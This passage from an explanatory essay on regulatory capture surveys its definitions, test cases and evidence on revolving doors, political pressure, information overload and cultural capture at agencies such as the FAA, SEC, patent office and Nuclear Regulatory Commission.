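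A shortage of staff can produce the same lenient record as capture. An agency with forty inspectors for a thousand plants will miss violations whatever its officials think of the industry. An investigator therefore has to find out why the agency is short of staff. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) lists defunding agencies among the ways capture comes about, and if firms lobbied for the budget cuts to escape inspection, they are responsible for the shortage.

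Deception is harder to classify. Officials who approve an aircraft part based on falsified tests are still trying to protect travellers, and would have refused had they known the truth. They do not fit Posner's description of capture, in which firms make war on an agency and turn it into their vassal. Yet a firm that misleads its regulator year after year does direct regulation away from the public interest by its own intent and action, so Carpenter and Moss's wording seems to cover it. If the officials discover the deception and carry on as before, fraud alone no longer explains their leniency.

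Elected politicians may also order an agency to be lenient. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, whose mine safety research Moss and Carpenter describe, call this "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". Voters who dislike such a policy can elect someone else, but they may never learn that an official has been captured. However, Carpenter and Moss allow that an industry can also capture a legislature and obtain a favourable statute. Posner would not call that regulatory capture, because an agency that carries out a law written for the industry's benefit is doing what the legislature intended.

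### Four test cases

In the first case, an airline uses ten years of records from many carriers to show, truthfully, that a required inspection has never found a fault that a later check would have missed. The airline acts deliberately and only for financial gain, but this is not capture, because travellers lose nothing when the FAA drops the rule. Outsiders will find that easier to believe if the agency publishes the records and has its own engineers examine them.

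An understaffed agency that copies an industry standard without any prompting has not been captured. The standard may be too weak, and people may die as a result, but the industry did nothing to bring about the decision, and what the agency needs is more engineers. It would count as capture if a trade association had written a weak standard in the hope that the agency would adopt it.

When voters in an oil region want lax rules, whether an agency serves the public by following their wishes depends on whose interests count. If a spill would harm only the region, and its people understand the danger and prefer the jobs, the agency is serving the public as a democratic majority defines it. If the oil would also reach other coasts, the regional majority is only part of the public. Lax rules might then be bad for the country by any measure, but they would be capture only if the industry had caused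 them. Christopher Carrigan studied the US offshore oil regulator and found that voters and legislators were pushing in the same direction as the companies.

However, the industry may have helped shape voters' opinions. Shapiro argues that conservative interests have spent billions of dollars since the 1980s to turn the public against regulation. Such influence on public opinion is sometimes called "deep capture". Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a change in opinion counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately pursued it for their own benefit.

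Finally, a firm backs a strict rule that saves lives and also hurts its rivals. Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, argues that governments should sometimes create such firms deliberately. Fossil fuel companies can block a carbon tax, but legislators could subsidise clean-energy companies, which would grow and eventually lobby for the tax to increase their profits. He thinks the dominant industry often fails to prevent this, partly because its managers focus on the short term and partly because a subsidy to a rival is harder to block than a tax on oneself. In his account, similar shifts in power led to rules on air bags and toxic waste that powerful industries had previously blocked.

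Wansley calls this capture because the firms would be using the state for their own profit. It is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because regulation moves towards the public interest. The rule saves the same number of lives whatever the firms' motive. But suppose the firms also persuade the agency to require a certificate that prevents no accidents and is expensive for small competitors. That requirement is entry-barrier capture, though the capture is weak as long as the rest of the rule does more good than the certificate does harm.

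Real cases are often hard to classify as capture or not. In the 2000s, the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. Wallach thinks this is easily explained as an attempt to hinder new competitors, but that motive alone cannot show whether the regulation was good for the public.

### Disputes over the definition

Posner suggests that scholars might retire the term "regulatory capture" for clarity. The early theorists wrote about agencies that ran an industry much like a cartel, several of which Congress has since abolished. Many newer agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, deal with a type of harm across the whole economy, and firms mostly want them to be less strict. Posner sees little resemblance between wanting a less strict agency and taking one over to use against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree that regulation has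 changed, but prefer to widen the definition of capture.

Posner's history fits some safety agencies better than others. The FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each still deal mainly with one industry, whose firms have strong reasons to cultivate them. Writers can also answer his complaint about clarity by saying which kind of capture they mean, since entry-barrier and corrosive capture harm the public in different ways and need different remedies.

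Other critics think requiring intent excludes too much. Carpenter and Moss concede that this requirement may lead them to miss real cases, but believe false accusations of capture are currently the more common error. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review, defines cultural capture by the social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs with those of the firms they oversee, and does not require that any firm intended this. If an inspector comes to see every risk as the airlines do, passengers are in the same danger whether or not an airline planned it.

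Shapiro would get round this problem by presuming capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, and letting the agency defend its choices. He argues that most protective statutes tell agencies to protect people as far as is reasonable, while firms can be expected to want as little regulation as possible. The presumption puts the burden of proof on officials, who have the records, rather than on critics, who usually do not. But a firm with good evidence may also win consistently, and Carpenter's neutral drug regulator would fall under suspicion too. Consistent agreement with industry is therefore a good reason to investigate an agency, but not enough to conclude that it has been captured.

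Some definitions are much wider still. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, who write about environmental regulation, define capture as the quest for excessive influence, so even a failed attempt would count. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) cite Shapiro's definition, list 27 mechanisms that enable capture, and count 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI companies and governments. One of the most frequent categories covers violations and contentious readings of laws such as copyright and privacy law. A company that breaks copyright law has evaded regulation, but that alone does not redirect an agency. The count covers tactics that appear in news coverage, and Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how far capture occurs.

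The public interest remains the most disputed element. Wallach complains that an accusation of capture lets accusers avoid showing why a policy is bad, since they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of the industry. His example is the Food and Drug Administration's attempt in the 1990s to regulate tobacco under existing drug law. One contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book treated opposition to the attempt as a sign of the industry's power. But every former chief counsel of the agency had opposed it too, and the law might have required a complete ban on cigarettes, which even people who didn't sympathize with tobacco companies could reasonably fear.

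Some evidence suggests that people use the word in this self-serving way. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents in which they had taken part. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even though she gave every group the same definition. Some of them may have been right, since capture also leaves some groups worse off. An accusation from a losing group is therefore no better proof of capture than a benefit to the industry, and an investigator has to find out why the officials decided as they did.

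## How careers, budgets and political pressure move a regulator

An airline that wants to inspect a part half as often can give the official who decides a reason to agree, even though she receives none of the money it saves. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) lists several ways an industry can do this. Bribes are possible but uncommon. The hope of a later job with a regulated firm, or with a law firm that works for it, is more widespread. Personal ties encourage officials to treat people in the industry kindly, and an industry can spare an agency's managers public criticism. Firms can also work through elected politicians who have power over the agency, using campaign contributions and the votes of employees, suppliers and towns that depend on their plants.

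Suppose an FAA official could earn $60,000 a year more at an airline and expects to work for another ten years. The airline job is then worth about $600,000 more to her than staying, and each percentage point added to her chance of getting it is worth about $6,000. She has an incentive to be lenient even if the airline promises her nothing, as long as she believes it prefers to hire officials it considers reasonable.

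*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows in a model that a firm may prefer offering regulators jobs to bribing them, because its hiring is a public sign that it rewards leniency. Everyone at the agency can see which former colleagues the firm has hired, whereas a bribe has to stay secret.

### The price of an honest report

In a 1991 paper, Laffont and Tirole asked how a legislature should respond to such rewards. Their model has three levels: Congress, an agency and a monopoly whose price and costs the government regulates. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and Congress cannot tell which. The agency investigates for Congress and finds either proof of the firm's technology or nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide it and report that the search failed.

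An efficient firm gains if the agency keeps quiet. Its cost per unit is β − e, where β depends on the technology and e is the managers' effort to save money. This effort costs the managers ψ(e). If the efficient firm's β is lower by Δβ, it can pass for an inefficient firm while making less effort, and keep the difference as profit:

Φ = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ).

Once Congress sees the proof, it pays the firm less and this profit disappears. Φ is therefore the most the firm would spend to keep the agency silent.

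Much of that spending would be wasted on the way. Bribes carry legal risks, officials would rather have cash than the same amount in entertainment, and many dislike betraying the public. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give officials something they value at one dollar. Congress can then keep the agency honest if the reward for handing over the proof, R, satisfies

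R ≥ Φ ÷ (1 + λ).

The same reasoning applies to a safety agency, although Laffont and Tirole did not write about one. Suppose a manufacturer knows that a part needs a $10 million redesign, and the agency's engineers find out. Their silence is worth $10 million to the firm, but if the firm spent all of that on future jobs for them, they would value the jobs at only $4 million, so 1 + λ is 2.5. The legislature must make an honest report worth at least $4 million to the engineers. If it offered only $3 million, the firm could spend $8 million on jobs that they value at $3.2 million and still save $2 million. To beat a reward of $4 million, the firm would have to spend more than the redesign costs.

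The reward for a test report can include promotion, a larger budget or anything else the officials value, since no legislature pays civil servants $4 million for one. In safety regulation, officials who hide a report also risk being exposed by an accident. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent and they would lose careers and reputations worth $10 million, their expected loss is $1 million, so the reward needs to be worth only the other $3 million.

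The legislature can also reduce the reward it needs to offer. Bans on taking industry jobs make it more expensive for the firm to pass value to officials. If only $2 million reached them, a reward of $2 million would be enough. The legislature can also reduce how much the officials' silence is worth to the firm. If the firm could recover half the cost of the redesign from its customers, its stake would fall to $5 million, and $2 million would reach the officials at the original rate of waste.

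In Laffont and Tirole's analysis, Congress chooses to reduce the stake by moving towards contracts that reimburse the firm's costs. These contracts leave an efficient firm less profit to hide, but they also give firms less reason to be efficient. Rewards are costly too, because the taxes that fund them distort the economy. Laffont and Tirole cite a rough US estimate that this distortion wastes 30 cents for each dollar raised, so a $4 million reward would waste $1.2 million. In their main model, Congress always prevents collusion, so no bribe is ever paid, but the public bears the cost of prevention through less efficient contracts. Preventing bribery may therefore be expensive even at an agency with no record of it.

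In the model, the public is also weak for a second reason, besides the difficulty of organising. An agency's power lies in hiding information, so the groups with the most influence are those that gain when the legislature knows less. Consumers in the main model want the truth reported, so they have no influence even if they organise. Travellers are in much the same position because, unlike a manufacturer, they cannot gain from buying the agency's silence about a weak part.

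### Capture by threat

A firm can also punish an official for refusing to favour it. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models policy makers who want to be re-elected and would always choose good policies if nobody harassed them. When a pressure group can harass them, even honest and able policy makers choose good policies only in some circumstances. Di Tella's examples of harassment, in an interview with ProMarket, include smear campaigns and costly litigation.

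An official at a safety agency is unelected but can still lose her job. Suppose that refusing an airline's request would bring a lawsuit and hostile press coverage that she would pay $50,000 to avoid, and that her job is worth $400,000 to her. She will refuse only if giving in would raise her chance of losing the job by more than 12.5 percentage points. She would still refuse a plainly dangerous request, because an accident would probably end her career. But she would give in when the danger is uncertain, as it is in most disputes about safety margins.

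If the post were worth $800,000 to her, she would refuse whenever giving in raised the risk of losing it by more than 6.25 percentage points. For this reason, one of Dal Bó and Di Tella's two remedies is to make office more valuable to officials. The other is to make harassment more expensive. Laffont and Tirole would pay officials for a particular honest report, whereas a more valuable post gives an official more reason to resist every threat.

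Threats can cost a firm less than bribes, because the firm pays a bribe when the official complies but has to carry out a threat only when the official refuses. Successful threats therefore leave little evidence, which may be why researchers have studied jobs and campaign money much more. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), which models bribes and punishment together, concludes that threats also discourage able people from entering public office by making it less rewarding.

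### Leniency or a show of skill

The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, may make officials more lenient or stricter, depending on why firms hire them. Under what economists call the rent-seeking hypothesis, firms want people who can influence former colleagues, so officials have reason to build friendships and avoid offending future employers. The human-capital hypothesis holds that firms want people who understand the rules, which gives officials reason to master them and earn a reputation for winning hard cases.

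The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) reports that examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while those with law degrees can start at as much as $160,000 in private practice.

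Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group, so examiners could not simply pick strong applications from firms they liked. They granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent. The lowest estimate accounts for some examiners being lenient with everybody and some firms doing well with every examiner.

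An examiner might still have joined a firm because its applications had impressed her. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that never hired her but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did, since she might have hoped to work for them too. She was about 5 percentage points more likely to grant their applications. Examiners favoured future employers by an average of 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when more firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old colleges, where they tended to look for work, while those who stayed showed no such preference.

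The extra patents were also worse by a common measure of an invention's quality, as later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often. Their quality matters because some of the office's refusals might have been mistakes, so leniency alone would not show that the public lost anything.

These results strongly support the rent-seeking hypothesis, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires intent, and the results do not show that the law firms intended the leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasise that no explicit deal is necessary, because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. An examiner may avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that the other patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than patents granted by their colleagues. The prospect of a private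 job may have improved most of the work these examiners did while biasing some of their decisions.

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, the evidence mostly favours the human-capital hypothesis. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. For each case, the researchers recorded the damages, whether the lawyers referred it for criminal prosecution and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

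SEC lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases where the SEC collected any, but did not differ in how often their cases led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Moving from the middle to the 75th percentile of specialisation in this defence work was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. The result held after deHaan and colleagues adjusted for the lawyers' education and experience, though such adjustments cannot fully separate effort from talent.

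However, among lawyers who went to specialist firms, some outcomes were weaker if they had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if the new firm employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are presumably more useful in those settings, so these exceptions fit the rent-seeking hypothesis.

The study also misses investigations that the SEC dropped, because the agency does not publish the names of the companies involved. Dropping an investigation would be the greatest favour an SEC lawyer could do for a company. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tested for this kind of favour indirectly by examining cases with heavy press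 coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped. They found no sign of leniency in those cases, but that is weak evidence about cases that drew little coverage.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former employees of US bank regulators. More of these employees moved to the private sector when and where regulators took more severe action against banks, such as terminating deposit insurance. The researchers reasoned that fewer would move under strict enforcement if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. They prefer an explanation they call regulatory schooling, in which officials learn complicated rules and then use that knowledge to get private-sector jobs. The danger then is that officials will favour needlessly complex rules, which might also burden small banks more than large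 ones.

Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent". Their data show how many people left, but not whether they had been strict or lenient. Banks need more staff who understand the rules when enforcement is strict, and they could fill those posts with the most lenient officials available. An earlier study they cite, by Cohen in 1986, points the other way. It found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted in its favour more often in their final year.

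The three main studies become easier to reconcile when one asks what the new employer stood to gain.

| Officials | Usual new employer | Would leniency help that employer? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Law firms that file applications | Yes, their clients get patents | More grants, of lower quality, to future employers |
| SEC trial lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Law firms that defend companies | Only partly, since strict enforcement brings them clients | Tougher results on average, with exceptions |
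| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | Banks and other private firms | Yes for banks, though they also need people who know the rules | More departures when enforcement is strict |

A law firm that defends companies does not pay the damages its future recruit wins, and may admire her for winning them, whereas a patent firm gains directly when an examiner is generous. This explanation is a conjecture, and three agencies are too few to test it, but it explains why the first two studies disagree. A review of the research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise found that scholars' conclusions about the revolving door vary with the agency they study.

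### Pressure through legislators

Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress serves the public, but conceded that this was oversimplified because interest groups influence its members too. Congress controls an agency's powers and budget and can embarrass it with investigations, so an airline's allies in Congress can punish the agency for an honest report.

Budget cuts are the most direct threat, because an agency with less money must inspect less. In 1999 newspapers reported that Microsoft had pressed Congress to cut funds for the Justice Department's antitrust office, which was then suing the company. Hearings are less damaging, but an agency's leaders may spend weeks preparing for one and then have to defend an unpopular decision on the record. A committee member can use a hearing to ask why the FAA has grounded an airline that employs thousands of her constituents. None of this requires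 a bribe or even a change in the law, and the committee member may sincerely believe the FAA is wrong.

Appointments can change an agency more thoroughly. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost its executive director for operations, its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts. Two new commissioners joined in December, and in January 2026 the president made one of them, Ho Nieh, chairman. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, the new commission has a mandate to completely rebuild the agency's rules and workforce. A change ordered by an elected president is capture only if the industry was behind it.

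Campaign money can influence an agency even if no politician contacts it. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies donate partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. An agency that penalises a firm may face a long political dispute, but it cannot know beforehand which firms would start one. Heavy political spending is a believable signal because it is expensive. In their model, large donors comply less than small donors, yet the agency monitors large donors less. An agency concerned only with safety would monitor the least compliant firms most closely.

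Gordon and Hafer tested the model by comparing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence for this prediction but only qualified support for a second, that firms with publicly visible problems spend less on politics, presumably because the agency will have to act against them anyway.

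Other differences between plants could affect such comparisons. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that differences in safety results among US nuclear plants partly reflect which inspectors the agency sends, and that it more often sends less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Distance would explain Gordon and Hafer's result only if the large donors also owned the remote plants. Still, a gap in an inspection record may not be political.

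*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, a study of air pollution, deals with this difficulty better. It uses close elections, in which the winner is nearly a matter of chance, to compare firms with and without a connection to a politician in office. It reports no difference in regulated emissions or in the number of investigations by the Environmental Protection Agency. Yet connected firms faced less enforcement and lower penalties, especially if their politician could influence the agency's officials. The difference in treatment apparently arose after the agency investigated, whereas in the nuclear study it appeared earlier, in how closely the agency watched.

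Neither result shows the officials' motives. They may have feared for their budget, or merely wanted to avoid tedious arguments with a congressional office. *Influence by Intimidation* (2022) offers a theory close to Gordon and Hafer's, in which a firm lobbies a regulator to communicate how much trouble it could cause later, and the regulator judges whether to believe this from the firm's commitment to lobbying. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, a study of state electric utility regulators, argues that those with a long time left before reappointment are less sensitive to immediate pressure from elected politicians.

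### From patents and finance to safety

Some of the evidence on political pressure comes from nuclear inspections and pollution limits, which are forms of safety regulation. The best evidence on the revolving door comes from patent examiners and SEC lawyers, who don't regulate safety, so whether it applies to the official at the FAA depends on how much her work resembles theirs.

The small job market for safety specialists is a reason to expect leniency. An engineer who certifies aircraft or inspects reactors often regulates the few companies that want her skills, and if she offends one of them, she may lose a large share of her possible employers. An SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms, few of which she has opposed directly.

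Unlike patent examiners, safety officials risk being blamed after an accident, which should make them cautious about approving a new aircraft or reactor. That risk affects small decisions much less, such as accepting a late repair or leaving a minor fault out of a report. Like inspectors, patent examiners make many decisions that their supervisors barely check, so the patent results probably apply best to routine inspection.

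The human-capital hypothesis also applies to safety. An inspector who finds a dangerous fault that others missed shows the airline a skill worth paying for. She would gain less by insisting on a precaution that the airline considers wasteful, even if the benefit to the public justified the cost. The prospect of an industry job could therefore make her stricter about dangerous faults but more relaxed about safety margins.

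Researchers would have trouble testing whether the revolving door affects decisions at safety agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann could measure the quality of a million patent decisions because patents receive citations. Safety decisions are harder to judge because serious accidents are rare and an unsafe approval may cause no harm for decades. Most accusations about the revolving door at these agencies therefore rest on individual careers.

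One such case concerns Jeffrey Merrifield, whose term on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended on 30 June 2007. On 11 July the Shaw Group, which serviced most US nuclear plants, announced that he would become a vice president of its power division, as Smallberg's organisation, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts in its *Letter to NRC Chairman Klein concerning former NRC Commissioner Merrifield* (2007). POGO complained in *Former NRC Commissioner Moves Through Revolving Door* that he had championed policies that benefited his future employer, including a rule that eased restrictions on early construction work at nuclear sites.

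The timing is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the job affected Merrifield's vote. He may have thought the old rule pointless, and the company may have hired him because he knew the industry and its regulator well. An investigator could compare his earlier votes on similar questions, find out when the job talks began and ask whether the commission's own staff had recommended the change. A commissioner makes only a few decisions, each on a different question, so there is less to compare than with patent examiners, who make hundreds.

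## How dependence on industry's knowledge shapes a regulator's judgement

Suppose an FAA official wants no job in the industry and fears nobody in Congress. She still has to decide whether an airline can safely inspect a part half as often, and almost everything she knows about the part comes from the airline and the manufacturer. She may side with them because she has no better source, because they have sent her more material than she can check, or because she has come to think as they do.

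### Deferring, banning or leaving alone

In *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), the political scientist Nolan McCarty examined regulators that have no better source of information than the industry they oversee. He set his analysis in the debate over financial reform after the crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks and limit what they could sell, while opponents wanted the government to leave the market alone. The Dodd-Frank Act took a middle course by strengthening the agencies that monitor the banks.

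McCarty argues, in Moss and Carpenter's summary, that even a regulator devoted to the public may be unable to write a good rule of its own for a very complex industry, because the information is too ambiguous and the agency has too little expertise. It can then rely on the industry, ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Relying on the industry may serve the public best, even though firms can use this to their advantage.

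Suppose a new aircraft engine would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, and only its manufacturer understands how it might fail. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

| Policy | Benefit | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the engine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it unregulated | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Adopt the manufacturer's standard | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
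| Adopt the standard an expert agency would write | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The agency cannot choose the last policy because nobody on its staff could write that standard. Its best choice is to adopt the manufacturer's standard. Adopting it costs the public less than either alternative, though a critic could truthfully say that the public is still losing $1.5 billion a year. The agency might also let the manufacturer's employees carry out some of the checks. But if the expected harm exceeded $10 billion a year even under the manufacturer's standard, the agency should ban the engine.

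The agency could also write its own standard and accept some mistakes. A simplified calculation, which is not McCarty's own, shows when this would be worse than deferring. Suppose the airline knows the best interval between inspections but asks for one that is longer by b flight hours. If the agency set the interval itself, it would typically miss the best one by e hours in either direction. If harm grows with the square of the miss, the agency should defer when

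b² < e².

Suppose the airline's figure is biased by 200 hours and the agency's honest guess is typically off by 300. If harm is measured by the square of the error, the airline's figure does less harm, since 40,000 is less than 90,000. If the agency hired engineers who reduced its typical error to 100 hours, it should set the interval itself. A more complex technology makes the agency's error larger, so the agency has reason to tolerate more bias.

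McCarty reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, the agency can learn about an industry only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A strict agency may therefore learn less than a lenient one. For example, a manufacturer might not develop a better test for cracks if it expected the agency to require the test and set a very strict limit.

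An agency in this position has no available policy that would serve the public better, and the firm did not cause the agency's ignorance. The agency still looks captured to an outsider, because the firm asks for a lenient standard, usually gets it and profits from it.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort recommended dividing oversight among several regulators where officials might hide what they know in return for favours. Each regulator would hold only part of the information, which would make collusion harder for the firm. But Moss and Carpenter point out that if the problem is instead a lack of expertise, dividing the agency may leave each part even more dependent on the industry. McCarty recommends giving key staff careers and training that are more independent of the firms.

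Complexity does not always leave a regulator so dependent on industry's knowledge. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation, which can overcome the problem by producing information. A drug company must run trials before selling its product, so the regulator receives evidence that might not otherwise exist.

Firms can also add to the complexity. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, models banks that search for arguments against tighter regulation. A sophisticated bank can more easily produce an argument that the regulator does not understand. The regulator would damage its reputation by admitting this, so it approves weak banks that it ought to restrict. Here the industry's action does explain the leniency, and the regulator could avoid it by saying that it does not follow the argument.

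### More information than an agency can use

A regulator may understand every document it receives and still lack the time to judge them all. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator's decisions through excessive information. She blames a lack of filters on what agencies receive. An appeal court limits the length of briefs, but an agency making a rule must consider everything that anyone submits, and those who submit it bear none of the burden of reading it. Court rulings also encourage firms to submit too much.

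Groups that represent the public suffer most when the issues become more numerous and technical. A campaign group then needs more experts to follow the issues and finds it harder to explain to its donors why they matter, so it may drop out partway through the process. That leaves the agency hearing only from industry, which is also the side most likely to sue.

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency proposes that chemical plants test their valves for leaks every month. The industry files 4,000 pages of comments, including 60 technical objections. An official who reads 20 pages an hour needs 200 hours, or five working weeks, just to read them. An environmental group with one engineer gives up after the first few hundred pages. One objection is that monthly tests are impractical for one type of valve, and nobody has sent the agency any evidence against it. The official suspects the claim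 is exaggerated, but she has a deadline and knows a court could strike down the rule if she answers it badly. She changes the requirement to one test every three months.

Firms can sway an agency's decisions by filing more information than its officials can process, even if those officials don't share the industry's view and have been offered nothing. Wagner calls this information capture and stresses that it works even on officials who are determined to resist it. She thinks it can also happen when firms are not trying to manipulate anyone, because each has good reason to put every argument on the record. That unintentional version would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent by the industry. One remedy would be to limit what participants may file. Hiring more experts would also help, but firms could respond by filing more pages.

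### Seeing the industry's side

Even officials with enough time and knowledge may be more receptive to some people than to others. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social networks. He calls this cultural capture.

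One of his examples began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley of California sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under the rule, only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its credit-card business, applied to the fees. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

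Group identity could change such a decision. Suppose two officials both want borrowers to be better off. One who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will readily accept that the rule should make credit cheaper overall, while one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers will want more proof. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An employee of the bank's existing regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was on the team.

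Status may have affected the rules on capital, the funds a bank must have to absorb losses. The old rules were crude, since they treated every mortgage as half as risky as any commercial loan. Banks wanted to use statistical models that estimated their likely losses. Famous economists supported the new approach, and many regulators could not follow the mathematics. An official might let a bank calculate its own capital requirement partly to avoid seeming behind the times.

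Personal relationships matter more in routine enforcement. An employee of the US offshore oil regulator in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected, and that some had lifelong friends there. An inspector who finds a faulty valve on a friend's platform might give him a week to fix it instead of reporting a violation.

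Kwak cites experiments and field studies as evidence for these mechanisms. In one experiment, people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the researchers had in effect assigned the label at random. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues who could see her work, but only if they often worked the same shifts. These studies make it plausible that such pressures affect regulators too, but they do not show how strong the pressures are in an agency, where officials have professional standards and must give reasons for their decisions.

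The evidence about regulators themselves is thinner. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that he found it hard to distinguish cultural capture from ordinary ideology, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more possible causes than are needed to explain them. Financial deregulation also had the support of academic theory, think tanks and presidents who appointed officials already in favour of it, and Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably contributed. If he is right, cultural capture may be harder to correct than corruption, because a better offer from the other side would sway a corrupt official but not one who sincerely believes in her decisions.

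### What public comments reveal

Researchers can look for industry's influence in public comments, since agencies publish both the comments and the rules that follow. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence, a view that Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee challenged in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites their work, among other studies, as systematic evidence that comments influence rules, in their case at the Department of Labor. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in studies by Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors, including the 2006 paper, agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments, and well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. It also found that businesses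 commenting on AI rules cited less evidence than universities or civil society groups.

Alexander Love reached a different result in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

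The Yackees' finding does not prove capture, because businesses may have had the better arguments. Wallach made this objection to Susan Webb Yackee's later study of transport rules. Suppose the Department of Labor proposes requiring a guard on a cutting machine, and manufacturers reply that the guard will jam and workers will take it off. If the department requires a better guard instead, a researcher will record a success for business, but the workers will be safer. Businesses can also afford to write detailed comments. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

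Love's result does not refute capture either, because a count of citations gives a trivial request the same weight as a crucial one. If an agency cites 30 industry comments, rejects 29 and accepts the one that delays the rule by five years, about 97 per cent of the citations involve no change to the rule, yet the industry may have won what it most wanted. Firms can also influence a rule before the agency publishes its proposal, which leaves them less to ask for in their comments.

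An agency can even favour an industry by ignoring comments. In 2003 the Comptroller's office proposed two rules that would exempt national banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters. Kwak reports that, excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules, but the agency kept the central provisions. A researcher who looked only at whether comments changed the text would conclude that the agency had resisted outside pressure.

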